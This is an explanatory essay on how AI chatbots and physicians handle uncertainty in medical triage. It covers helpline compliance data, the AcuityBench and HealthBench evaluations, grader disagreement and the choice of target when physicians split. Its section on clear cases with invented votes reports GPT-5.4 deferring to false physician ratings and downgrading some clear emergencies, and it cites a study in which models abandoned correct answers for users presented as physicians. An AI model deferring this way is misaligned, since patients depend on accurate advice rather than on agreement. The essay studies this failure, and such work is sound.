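The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. The difference in how often people switched diagnoses is weak evidence for it, because people have no reason to switch when the AI agrees with them, and switching almost half the time when it disagrees looks more like deference. The change in confidence is better evidence, but the average after disagreement combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident, while people who switched were slightly more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

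The rise in confidence after agreement is the more worrying result for triage. The program agreed or disagreed at random, so its agreement was no evidence that the diagnosis was right, yet it made people almost a point more confident. Someone who hopes their chest pain is heartburn could likewise become more confident if a chatbot simply agrees. The researchers recommend that such systems communicate uncertainty, but they didn't test whether doing so would reduce the effect. They measured which diagnosis people chose and how confident they were in it, in a mostly young sample recruited largely through the researchers' own networks.

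### What callers do after telephone advice

Unlike these experiments, research on telephone helplines includes records of what people did after getting advice. *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) linked calls to London's NHS 111 line between 2013 and 2017 with records of urgent and emergency care. The advice was recorded for only about a third of the 3.6 million episodes of illness.

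| Advice | Next contact matched the advice | No further service recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambulance | 69% | 10% |
| Emergency department | 42% | 34% |
| Primary or community care | 35% | 54% |
| Self-care | 83% | 83% |

For self-care, the two columns are the same because using no other service counted as following the advice. The primary care figure is probably too low, since the linked records covered out-of-hours doctors but apparently not ordinary daytime appointments. The emergency figure doesn't have that problem. Of callers told to go to an emergency department, 42% went there next, and another 22% went to an out-of-hours doctor or an urgent care center.

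Compliance varies between helplines. Nakubulwa and colleagues cite an Australian study, *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older* (Tran, Gibson and colleagues, 2017), in which 68.6% of callers followed advice to go to an emergency department immediately.

According to earlier research that Nakubulwa and colleagues review, the most common reasons for not following advice were that callers remembered it differently from what the helpline had recorded, their symptoms had changed, or they wanted a second opinion. Callers who already planned to go to an emergency department were more likely to follow advice to go. If people misremember a single instruction, they will probably have more trouble with a list of conditions. With a chatbot, they can at least reread the advice on the screen.

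These records can't show whether people follow conditional advice. A nurse might tell a parent to keep a child at home but go to the hospital if the child's breathing gets worse. A parent who goes for that reason has followed the advice, but the records show someone who was told to use self-care and went to an emergency department. In London, 5% of callers told to look after themselves went to an emergency department next. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) found that 11% of patients in Yorkshire and the Humber did so after advice to use self-care or primary care. Some of these people may have ignored the advice, and others may have followed its conditions. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what signs each caller was told to watch for and whether those signs appeared.

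### Doubted emergencies and trusted reassurance

No published trial appears to have compared how hedged and confident versions of the same triage advice affect whether people seek care or what happens to their health. The effect of uncertainty statements on real decisions about care is therefore unknown, and both versions raise concerns.

Hedging may lead people to ignore good emergency advice. Many callers don't go to hospital even when a helpline tells them to, and a chatbot that adds "but I could be wrong" gives a reluctant person another reason to wait. Confident reassurance may also lead people who need care to stay home, and it is easier to follow than a referral because the person doesn't have to do anything.

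The two dangers arise in different answers, and an example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose 1,000 people consult a chatbot and 100 of them have an emergency. The chatbot correctly tells the other 900 to stay home. Without hedges, 80% of people told to go to the hospital do so, and 10% of people told to stay home go anyway. Now suppose a hedge makes people ten percentage points less likely to follow the advice, whichever it is.

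| Answers with a hedge | Emergencies reaching hospital if the chatbot recognizes 90 | Emergencies reaching hospital if it recognizes 50 | Unnecessary trips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73 | 45 | 90 |
| All | 65 | 45 | 180 |
| Only "stay home" | 74 | 50 | 180 |

If the chatbot recognizes most emergencies, hedging every answer keeps eight more people with an emergency away from the hospital and doubles the number of unnecessary trips. Hedging only the reassuring answers brings in just one more person with an emergency and causes 90 more unnecessary trips. Even with the weaker chatbot, it causes 18 more unnecessary trips for each additional person with an emergency who goes in.

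Hedging reassurance is so inefficient in this example because a vague hedge affects healthy and sick people equally. Conditional advice could bring in the same emergency patients with far fewer unnecessary trips, if people read the condition and act on it. This evidence gives some reason to state emergency advice plainly and to attach specific warning signs to reassurance. But it comes from experiments on other tasks, and real readers might behave differently. Some of the people Kopka and colleagues interviewed responded to confusing advice by choosing more urgent care, so hedging emergency advice might frighten some readers into seeking emergency care.

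Chat logs alone won't show what people do with uncertain advice because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they record what users type next but mostly not what they later decide. A company with a consumer chatbot could run the missing trial by varying the wording of the advice while keeping the recommended level of care the same, then asking people a few days later where they went. Google's *SymptomAI* experiment with Fitbit users shows that a company can randomize users and follow them up on a large scale.

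## What expert review of uncertainty statements can establish

Until a company runs that trial, the best evidence on uncertainty statements comes from physicians who rate their quality. In the most direct review so far, an emergency physician gave GPT-5.4's statements an average of 4.75 out of 5 but chose a different level of care from the model in half of the cases.

### What makes an uncertainty statement good

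In triage, a good uncertainty statement names the deciding question, says which answer points to which level of care, and omits doubts that would change nothing. Someone whose calf has swollen after a long flight might read any of these:

| Statement | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| "This could be a clot, a strained muscle or a cyst behind the knee." | Lists causes without saying which one matters |
| "It depends on whether there is a clot, and I can't tell." | Names the question but not what to do about it |
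| "Only a scan can show whether this is a clot. If a clinic can scan your leg tomorrow, go there. If not, or if you have chest pain or trouble breathing, go to the emergency department now." | None |

The third statement doesn't mention the muscle or the cyst, because neither would send the person to hospital tonight.

Emergency physicians have a similar task when they send people home without knowing what caused their symptoms. *Simulation-based mastery learning compared to standard education for discussing diagnostic uncertainty* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020) describes a checklist for these discharge conversations, which researchers developed with experts and patients. It has 21 items in seven categories. Only one category is about the lack of a diagnosis, while three cover what the patient should do next: follow-up, care at home and reasons to return.

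### How the AcuityBench review worked

Linzmayer and colleagues carried out the review in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4 received a case and the panel's split ratings. The prompt said that it was settling a disagreement among emergency physicians.
2. The model named the question that separated the competing levels, said what information would settle it, and chose one level.
3. An emergency physician from outside the panel read the case and the anonymized ratings, chose a level, and noted the source of the uncertainty.
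4. The physician then read the model's statement, without learning that a model had written it, and rated from 1 to 5 how accurately it identified the deciding question.

The model completed the first two steps for all 217 ambiguous cases. In 165 cases a single label had the most votes, and the model chose a different one in 77 of them. In 70 of the 217 cases, the model chose a different level of care from the one it usually chose without the ratings, less urgent in 39 cases and more urgent in 31. The ratings may not have caused all of these changes, because the two runs also used different prompts and randomness settings.

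The physician reviewed all 20 cases in which the panel's ratings ran from A to D and the model had changed its level.

| Result | Cases | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement rated 4 or 5 | 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| Statement rated 5 | 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |
| Physician chose the model's level | 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| Physician chose the panel's median | 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |

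The last two intervals overlap widely, so the review doesn't show that the model's levels were closer to the physician's than the panel's were. Also, at least six of the panel medians were boundary labels such as C|D, which a single level can only partly match.

Three of the five statements rated 4 lost a point because the physician wanted a longer list of possible causes. For example, for a person with brief numbness or tingling, the model's statement listed two possibilities, a passing sensation or the start of a stroke, and the physician wanted hormonal causes added. Adding them would improve the diagnosis, but it would improve the uncertainty statement only if a hormonal cause called for a different level of care.

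### The bat and the unequal pupils

In the case of the woman who had passed through a doorway near a bat, GPT-5.4 wrote that the key question was whether direct contact or a break in the skin was plausible. It added that being certain she had not been exposed would decide whether she needed rabies treatment, and it chose D. In a note, the physician contrasted passing through a doorway with waking up to find a bat in the room. A sleeping person might not notice a bite, but someone walking through a doorway probably would. The physician chose A and gave the model's statement a 5.

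The model's assessment and the physician's both addressed whether the bat could have touched the patient. The model recommended the emergency department because nobody could rule out contact, while the physician let her stay home because contact was unlikely.

The model and the physician took the opposite positions on the person who had hit their head and noticed pupils of different sizes. The model wrote that the question was whether the difference was new and caused by the injury, or harmless and always there. It said that a lasting or growing difference would justify going to the emergency department, especially with drowsiness, a severe headache, vomiting or signs of nerve damage, and it chose A. The physician described the choice as between bleeding and anxiety, chose D, and again rated the model's statement 5.

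Neither the physician nor the model was consistently more cautious. In a third case, an infant with a cough, both looked for signs that the child was struggling to breathe, but the physician chose A and the model chose C.

Linzmayer and colleagues selected only cases in which the model changed its level when it saw the panel's ratings. Its usual choice without the ratings must therefore have been less urgent than D for the bat and more urgent than A for the pupils, which was closer to the physician's choice in both cases. Two cases can't show that this happens often, but they are a reason not to assume that seeing other opinions improves a model's advice.

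In all ten cases where the physician and the model chose different levels of care, the physician still rated the uncertainty statement at least 4. A chatbot can therefore describe the uncertainty accurately and still recommend a level of care that a competent physician would reject, so a high rating for the description is not evidence that the recommendation is sound.

How much this matters to the person depends on the question. A parent can check how the infant is breathing, and once they report it, the physician and the model might well give the same advice. The woman with the bat may have nothing more to report, so if she is fairly sure that it didn't touch her, someone still has to decide whether that is enough.

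### What one reviewer can show

The 83% in the table is the lowest true rate that is reasonably consistent with 20 successes out of 20. If this physician would give a 4 or 5 to only 83% of such statements, 20 out of 20 would occur 2.5% of the time (*p*²⁰ = 0.025). The interval accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not in which physician rated them. This physician may have had unusual standards, as may the single clinician who audited conditional answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues.

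A more serious problem is that the AcuityBench physician saw no deliberately poor statements, so nobody knows how often the physician would rate such statements highly. Suppose a reviewer reads equal numbers of good and poor statements and gives a 4 or 5 to 95% of the good ones. If the reviewer also gives those marks to 70% of the poor ones, a high rating raises the chance that a statement is good from 50% to only 58%. If the reviewer gives them to just 10% of the poor ones, the chance rises to 90%.

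Physicians sometimes miss errors in fluent text. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. A reviewer whose only job is to judge accuracy would presumably catch more, because these physicians were answering messages rather than grading drafts.

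The difference between a 4 and a 5 probably means little. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study from October 2026, three experts rated models' answers to questions about health after childbirth. When nearly all the answers were good, the experts agreed poorly about which were more correct or safer. A second physician might also have given the 20 AcuityBench statements only 4s and 5s, but might have given the 4s to different statements.

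The selection of cases also limits the result. The model had changed its recommended level of care in every one, so these may be the cases where its recommendations were least stable. It might agree with the physician more often on the other 50 cases with ratings from A to D, and its statements for them might be better or worse.

The prompt included the split votes, so the review shows only that the model can explain a disagreement it has been told about, not that it would notice one when a patient writes in.

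Finally, no patient read the statements, and GPT-5.4 didn't write them for patients. The one about the pupils uses the term "anisocoria", and others refer to "peritoneal signs" and "autonomic instability". A physician could give such a statement full marks even if the person with the head injury couldn't understand it.

### Clear cases with invented votes

Linzmayer and colleagues also checked whether the model would find uncertainty where there was none. They took 40 cases on which the panel had agreed completely, 20 at level D and 20 at level A, and replaced the real ratings with a split vote copied from an ambiguous case. Each false vote included the correct level at least once. They then gave GPT-5.4 the same prompt as before.

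| Panel's level | Model kept it | Model changed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 14 of 20 | 5 to C, 1 to A |
| A | 18 of 20 | 2 to C |

The researchers conclude that the model relied mainly on the case and that the votes had a secondary influence, mostly when the description gave little detail. This fairly describes the 32 cases the model got right. But the model labeled 6 of 20 clear emergencies as less urgent (95% interval 12% to 54%) and advised monitoring at home in one of them.

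The researchers report no control run on the same 40 cases, so some of these errors might have occurred without the false votes. As a rough comparison, GPT-5.4 under-triaged about 45 of the 527 cases with one agreed level when it gave its ordinary letter answers. Even if all of those were emergencies, it would have missed only 17% of the 262 emergencies in that group, compared with 30% with the false votes. The votes probably did some harm, though 20 cases are too few to be sure.

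The prompt also gave the false votes authority by attributing them to board-certified emergency physicians. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık et al., 2026) found that models abandoned correct medical answers more readily when the prompt presented the user as a physician or medical student. A clinic that asks a model to settle disagreements among its staff should expect it to give some weight to a mistaken staff member's opinion.

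The prompt required an uncertainty statement every time, so GPT-5.4 had to describe a doubt even about emergencies on which nobody had disagreed. Linzmayer and colleagues read the statements in the cases that went wrong, but the outside physician rated none of the 40 statements about these emergencies. If some of them had been mixed in with the 20 statements the physician did rate, the ratings would have shown whether the physician could tell a real doubt from an invented one.

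### Grading answers with rubrics

Expert review can also use a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians write in advance. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or mistaken content. A grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total divided by the maximum possible. The conversations' seven themes include emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty, and asking for missing context.

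A rubric makes the standard explicit, but the total score can hide the most important failure. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for sending the person to the emergency department, 5 for listing warning signs, 5 for saying what is unknown and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except send the person there scores 12 out of 20, and 10 of those points are for handling uncertainty by listing warning signs and saying what is unknown.

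HealthBench sorts its 453 emergency-referral conversations into 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies, and 180 conditional emergencies, which are urgent only if some further fact holds. The AcuityBench panel split over about a quarter of the conditional emergencies it rated (31 of 120) and about a quarter of the non-emergencies (30 of 110). Knowing that the right advice depended on a missing fact therefore did not help predict where physicians would disagree.

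Physicians also disagree when they apply a rubric. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether an answer met one of 34 shared criteria. Most answers had two graders per criterion, and the graders disagreed 22.5% of the time.

A common summary of agreement in this setting is macro-F1. It averages agreement on criteria that were met and agreement on criteria that were not, so a grader can't do well by approving everything:

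$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2a}{2a+d}+\frac{2b}{2b+d}\right)$$

Here *a* is the share of pairs in which both physicians say "met", *b* the share in which both say "not met", and *d* the share in which they differ. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed in 22.5% of pairs, so *a* is about 0.66 and *b* about 0.12. The first fraction is then 0.85, the second 0.51, and their average 0.68. Agnoli and colleagues measured this average at 0.681 in a sample of 3,000 graded examples.

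The 0.51 means that when one physician says an answer fails a criterion, a second physician agrees only about half the time. A safety review is meant to find failures, so a review in which one physician found none is weaker evidence than it appears.

However, differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's grades. This makes it less likely that the AcuityBench reviewer was simply a generous grader, though HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria leave less room for generosity than AcuityBench's five-point scale.

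Disagreement varied with the kind of conversation:

| Conversations | Graders disagreed |
| --- | --- |
| Theme: hedging | 19.2% |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 25.8% |
| Theme: asking for context | 30.0% |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty that more information would not remove | 13.4% |
| Missing or unclear information | 28.0% |

The last three rows use labels that other physicians had assigned to a subset of the conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that missing information leads graders to disagree, but genuine medical ambiguity does not.

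The graders judged whether a written answer met a criterion, so their grades don't show that physicians agree about what to do in ambiguous cases. Two physicians who would send the person with the swollen calf to different places can still agree that an answer acknowledges the uncertainty. Similarly, the AcuityBench reviewer gave top marks to uncertainty statements attached to advice that he or she would not have given. The labels also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Part of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which the researchers couldn't measure because no physician graded the same answer twice.

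Physicians seem to agree less when an answer leaves the levels of care vague. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 matched decisions about Chinese models' answers. The groups agreed least on answers that often seemed plausible but left something out, such as when the patient should seek emergency care. A statement that ties each answer to a level of care is therefore easier to grade, and probably easier to follow.

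Using a model to grade doesn't remove these limits. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another (0.707 versus 0.681), so it is about as good as one more physician. Other automated judges do much worse. *CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave four smaller or older models 142 answers that physicians had failed, along with the correct diagnosis. The strictest of the four, GPT-4o-mini, still approved 48% of the answers.

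### A stronger review

A better test would start with several physicians who work independently and come from more than one specialty. Few studies do this. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people evaluated language models' health answers. Most panels had five members or fewer, and evaluators most often came from a single specialty.

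The cases should be a random mix of ambiguous and clear ones, and neither the model nor the reviewers should know which are which. A model should lose marks for describing a clear case, such as a headache with fever and a stiff neck, as ambiguous. The model should write its uncertainty statements as part of an ordinary answer to a patient, without seeing any physician's ratings.

Some of the statements should be foils, which are deliberately flawed versions shown to reviewers without their source. One foil could name the wrong deciding question, another could match the right question to the wrong levels of care, and a third could hide the right question among irrelevant doubts. Foils should match the genuine statements in length and tone, because writing can remain good even when accuracy falls sharply. When Ajmal M. and colleagues removed most of the useful clues from their cases, GPT-4o-mini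 still scored 0.88 out of 1 for communication, while its diagnostic precision fell to 0.45.

Reviewers should answer separate questions about each statement: whether it identifies the question that decides the level of care, whether it matches the possible answers to the right levels, whether it includes doubts that don't matter, and whether the recommendation is acceptable. Reviewers tend to agree more when the questions are specific. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), raters who scored medical consultations agreed moderately to strongly on criteria written for each case, but poorly on general ones such as whether the doctor explained information clearly.

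The review also needs more cases. Even with a perfect record, it would take 72 statements to raise the lower limit of the interval from 83% to 95%.

Physicians can't judge on their own whether a patient would understand a statement. In the trial McCarthy and colleagues designed, the people playing the patients filled in the checklist after each conversation, and a second rater scored at least half of the recordings. A review of chatbot answers could likewise ask people without medical training to read each one and say where they would seek care, how soon, and what would change their mind.

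## What a model should aim at when physicians disagree

Even a perfect review of uncertainty statements would not determine which recommendation is right. Suppose five physicians rate a case A, B, C, C and D, and each can defend their rating. A model still has to recommend a level of care, and it could aim at any of five targets.

| Target | Advice in this case |
| --- | --- |
| The panel's median | C |
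| The most cautious defensible level | D |
| The panel's whole spread of opinion | A 20%, B 20%, C 40%, D 20% |
| The patient's own preference about risk | Depends on the patient |
| What later happened to the patient | Unknown when the patient asks |

### The median and the most cautious level

*AcuityBench* uses the median, or middle rating. One careless physician can rarely move it far. If four physicians choose C and the fifth misreads the message and chooses A, the median is still C. The median is also the level closest to the five ratings overall, if advice one level too mild is as bad as advice one level too urgent.

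Few people would accept that condition. If the ratings A, B, C, C, D give the chances that each level is right, and each level of under-triage is *R* times as bad as each level of over-triage, then recommending C has an expected loss of 0.6 + 0.2*R*, and recommending D, the emergency department, has an expected loss of 1.4. The emergency department is the better choice if *R* is above 4. A benchmark that scores models against the median in effect sets *R* to 1.

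The median also leaves out the physicians' reasons. Suppose three physicians assume that the person with the candy can swallow and choose A ("stay home"), while two assume the person can't and choose D. The median is A, which is dangerous advice for anyone who can't swallow.

A model could instead aim at the most urgent level that any physician chose, since a missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip, but its advice would then tend to become more urgent as researchers recruited more physicians. If one physician in ten would choose D, the chance that at least one panel member chooses it is 41% with five physicians and 88% with 20. In the 70 *AcuityBench* cases with ratings from A to D, the model would send everyone to the emergency department, even if four of the five physicians had chosen A. Ignoring any level that only one physician chose would make the target steadier, but it would also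 discard that physician's rating when they had noticed something the others missed.

Models differ in how cautious they are when two levels of care are acceptable. Linzmayer and colleagues tested this on the 170 consensus cases with a boundary label, such as C|D. The models' most frequent answers fell within the accepted pair in 74% to 91% of cases. When they did, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level 75% of the time and GPT-5-mini 37%. Two people with the same calf swelling could get different advice from two products, and both answers would be acceptable under the benchmark.

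A model could usually stay within the pair by always answering C, because the pair included C in 139 of the 170 cases (82%). Qwen 2.5 7B stayed within the pair less often than that. Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like a program that always answers C. It stayed within the pair in every C|D case and 96% of B|C cases, but in only 13% of A|B cases.

### Settling the choice by protocol

Telephone nurses largely avoid choosing between targets because their protocols already assign a level of care to each of the caller's answers, starting with the most urgent level. Two callers who report the same facts should get the same advice, and anyone who objects to the advice can find the question that led to it.

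The system in *ALLMTS* applies 314 such protocols for adults. A language model, GPT-5.2, selects the protocol that fits a nurse's intake note and answers each of its questions yes or no. A fixed rule then determines the level of care. On 566 written scenarios with 14 possible recommendations, the system matched the reference answer 95% of the time. The same model without a protocol matched it 47% of the time and recommended overly urgent care in 44% of cases. Pasting the text of the right protocol into the prompt, without the question-by-question procedure, raised the match rate to 90%.

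These numbers show that a model can follow a protocol, but not that the protocol is right. The publisher of the protocols also wrote the scenarios, each to test a particular question, so an answer counts as correct if it matches the protocol, as the paper acknowledges. Accuracy fell to 41% and 58% on two sets of vignettes from other sources. Clinical experts judged that those vignettes lacked details the protocols needed, so a nurse would have had to ask a question first.

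The system is weakest when the note omits the deciding fact, because it treats anything unmentioned as absent. If the person with the candy didn't say whether they could swallow, the system would answer "no" to a question about trouble swallowing and move on to less urgent advice. Its developers are working on a version that can answer "unknown" and ask the caller.

A protocol can't remove a disagreement over values. Someone still has to decide whether a bat in a doorway calls for rabies treatment. But the people who write a protocol can make that decision once, with time to consult other physicians, and publish it. For common complaints, that is probably better than relying on whatever threshold a model acquired in training.

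### Matching the whole spread

Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers lose information when they reduce several people's labels to one. Plank prefers the term "variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all hold, and distinguishes variation from errors such as slips of attention. On this view, researchers should publish every rating and compare a model's answers with the full distribution. A panel that split A, B, C, C, D has the same median as one that chose C unanimously, but the full distribution preserves the difference.

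In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that scoring against a single label can penalize even a model that has learned the spread of ratings perfectly. A model that matched the five physicians' votes would give C a probability of 40%. Since C is also the most common rating, it would be scored as correct, and the model would look badly underconfident. In their experiment on pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people, a program that reproduced people's votes exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, while an ordinary language model looked better, with an error of 0.14.

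Linzmayer and colleagues therefore compared distributions on the 217 ambiguous cases. They asked each model for a letter five times and recorded the share of answers at each level, *P*. For the physicians' shares, *Q*, they divided each boundary label equally between its two levels. They then used two measures of distance. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, *M*:

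$$\text{JSD}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\ln\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap, and it ignores the order of the levels. Wasserstein-1 distance does take the order into account. It is the average number of levels by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_1=\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C\}}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

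Here *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at level *k* or a less urgent one. The largest possible distance is 3.

Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that none of the 12 models closely matched the physicians, and that the models' answers were more concentrated than the physicians'. The models' average divergences ranged from 0.245 to 0.327, and their average Wasserstein distances ranged from 0.816 to 0.957.

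Suppose a model answers C all five times when the physicians say A, B, C, C, D. To match the model, the A must move two levels and the B and D one level each, a total of four levels across five ratings, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.8. The divergence is 0.27. Both are close to the reported averages, so models could get scores like these by giving the same reasonable answer every time.

Zero is also an unrealistic standard. If physicians in general split in the same proportions as these five, a new panel of five would, by chance, differ from the first by an average of about 0.11 in divergence and 0.43 in Wasserstein distance. Baan and colleagues measured this kind of baseline by comparing a sample of 20 human votes with all 100. *AcuityBench* has only five ratings per case and reports no such baseline.

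The main objection to this target is that a person can't act on a distribution of recommendations. A model that matched the panel by varying its answers would tell one in five people with the same symptoms to stay home and another one in five to go to hospital. Someone who didn't like the first answer could ask again. A model may need an estimate of the spread to describe it, but it shouldn't choose its advice at random.

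### Whether concentrated answers show overconfidence

Three leading models' pooled answers reached a majority in 91.2% of ambiguous cases, compared with 8.3% for physicians. Linzmayer and colleagues selected these cases because physicians' ratings were split, so a low figure for physicians is expected. Pooling also makes a majority easy to reach. If three physicians were drawn at random from a population that splits 20%, 20%, 40% and 20% across the four levels of care, and each gave the same answer five times, at least two would agree about 66% of the time, which would produce a majority of the 15 answers. Most of the gap disappears in this example, but the models' 91.2% is still higher, so they probably resemble one another more than physicians do.

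Physicians who were unsure could choose a boundary label such as C|D, but the models had to give a single letter. A model's uncertainty could show up only as different answers across runs, such as C on some and D on others.

A model that recommends the same level of care every time isn't necessarily confident, because it can still say in prose that the choice is a close call. It can also be consistently wrong. *ALLMTS* ran a model without a protocol ten times on each of 50 scenarios, and in 12 of them the model gave the wrong level of urgency on all ten runs.

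Researchers can use agreement between a model's repeated answers to measure its confidence when questions have a right answer, because they can check whether agreement predicts accuracy. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this measure and found several models overconfident. Researchers can't make that check in ambiguous cases. A better test would be to ask the model how many of 100 emergency physicians would choose each level of care, then compare its answer with a large panel's ratings. A model that predicted all 100 would choose the same level in a case that split the panel would clearly be overconfident.

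The pooled answers leaned toward urgency by 0.32 levels on average, and by more for patient-portal messages (0.71) than for HealthBench conversations (0.16). Part of this lean may come from comparing typical answers with averages. In the example, the physicians' median is C, which is 3 on the scale, but their average is 2.6, so a model that always gave the median would appear to lean 0.4 levels toward urgency. GPT-5.4's most frequent answers were only about 0.2 levels more urgent than the panel's medians. Whether that is an error depends on the target, since a model aiming at the most cautious defensible level should lean toward urgency.

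### Replacing one physician with a model

Linzmayer and colleagues also replaced one physician's answers at a time with each model's most frequent answers, then recalculated the panel's agreement and median. Substituting GPT-5-mini raised agreement the most, from an alpha of 0.041 to about 0.137, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed it. The median changed in 32% to 39% of substitutions, depending on the model.

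A rise in agreement is weak evidence that a model judges like a physician. The researchers chose these panels because their members disagreed, so a new physician would probably have raised agreement too. The changes in the median also need to be compared with those a new physician would cause. If a new physician from the same population replaced a random member of the panel that said A, B, C, C, D, the median would change about 24% of the time. The models changed the median more often than that, but the figure could differ for other splits, and the study didn't test a sixth physician.

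### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have long had an exam for questions on which experts differ, called the script concordance test. It describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or plan, then adds a new fact. The examinee rates how far the fact supports or undermines the diagnosis or plan, from −2 to +2. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* explains that the answer most of an expert panel chose earns the most points. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) says that agreement with the panel is treated as evidence that the examinee uses information well. The test therefore measures how closely answers match those of experts, as *AcuityBench* does.

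McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. Models trained to reason step by step matched or beat medical students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They used the extreme ratings too often and changed their assessments in response to new facts that should have made no difference.

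This is better evidence of overconfidence than repeated sampling, because each rating shows how much the model would revise its judgment, but it is still indirect. The five-point scale can confuse expert panels, and critics have recommended three points instead. If physicians avoid +2 out of habit, a model could lose points for its style of rating. The models are also more than a year old, and the questions concern diagnosis and management rather than where to seek care. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that a script concordance score can't replace a score of how a model handles uncertainty in free text.

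### The patient's preference and the later outcome

When physicians consider more than one level of care defensible, there is a strong case for letting the patient's attitude to risk decide between them. If the patient isn't asked about risk, the model's own tendencies will determine the recommendation instead. McCoy told The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, that a planned benchmark will measure such tendencies, including how models weigh a patient's risk of death against the risk of disability.

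A person's preference helps when physicians agree on the risk and weigh the errors differently, as with the bat, but not when they disagree because a fact is missing. The person with the candy may strongly prefer to stay home, but if they can't swallow their saliva, they need a hospital. A model should therefore ask about swallowing before it asks about attitudes to risk.

Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion. Twenty physicians from one department could share a mistaken belief about swollen calves, and only records of what happened to patients would reveal it. But the outcome of a single case is a poor test of the advice. Suppose a model tells 1,000 people with a 2% risk of an emergency to see a doctor tomorrow, and 20 of them turn out to have one. Scoring by outcome marks 20 answers wrong and 980 right, although everyone got the same advice for the same reason. If missing an emergency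 is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency referral, the referral threshold is about 9%, so the advice was right for all 1,000. Likewise, telling someone with a 30% risk to stay home is bad advice even if they recover.

Outcomes are much more useful when pooled across many similar people. If 20 out of 1,000 had an emergency, the risk was about 2%, and physicians who had estimated 20% should revise their estimate. Pooled outcomes could resolve disagreements about risk, but not about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to recommend an unnecessary visit. Outcomes also depend on the advice itself. A person whose infection gets early treatment in an emergency department may recover so quickly that the trip looks unnecessary.

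A developer could therefore combine the targets, using outcomes to estimate risk, a published cost ratio to turn that risk into a default level of care, and physicians' ratings to check that default is defensible. The patient's preference could then change the default where more than one level is reasonable.

### Telling the patient that physicians would disagree

One reason to tell the patient that doctors would disagree is honesty. A person with a swollen calf who hears only "go to a clinic tomorrow" may assume that any doctor would say the same, and could choose differently if they knew otherwise. Telling them about the disagreement also lets them know that the case itself is hard. Few people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues interpreted a hedge that way.

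Telling people that doctors disagree could do harm if it lets them choose the advice they prefer. Someone who dreads hospitals may read that some doctors would let them stay home and ignore the rest. The model may also be wrong about the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict when physicians would disagree about whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion. Simple features such as length gave an AUROC of 0.58, and numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance. Disagreement over levels of care may be easier to predict, but a model that reported disagreement on such weak evidence would often be wrong.

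A sensible rule is to mention disagreement among physicians only when it could change what the person does, and to explain why they disagree rather than how many hold each view. If physicians disagree because a fact is missing, the model should ask for it. If most physicians would send the person to the emergency department, the model should tell the person to go now and leave out the minority view. The disagreement is worth mentioning when the relevant facts are known and the choice depends on how much risk the person will accept.

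The model still has to recommend something. It could tell the person with the swollen calf, "Some doctors would send you to the emergency department tonight, and others would accept a scan at a clinic tomorrow. I recommend going tonight, because you can't get a scan before Monday." It could tell the woman who passed the bat that contact was very unlikely, that rabies is almost always fatal, and that doctors who agree on both points still give different advice. It should then say which advice it would follow and why, so she can disagree with the reason if she weighs the risk differently.
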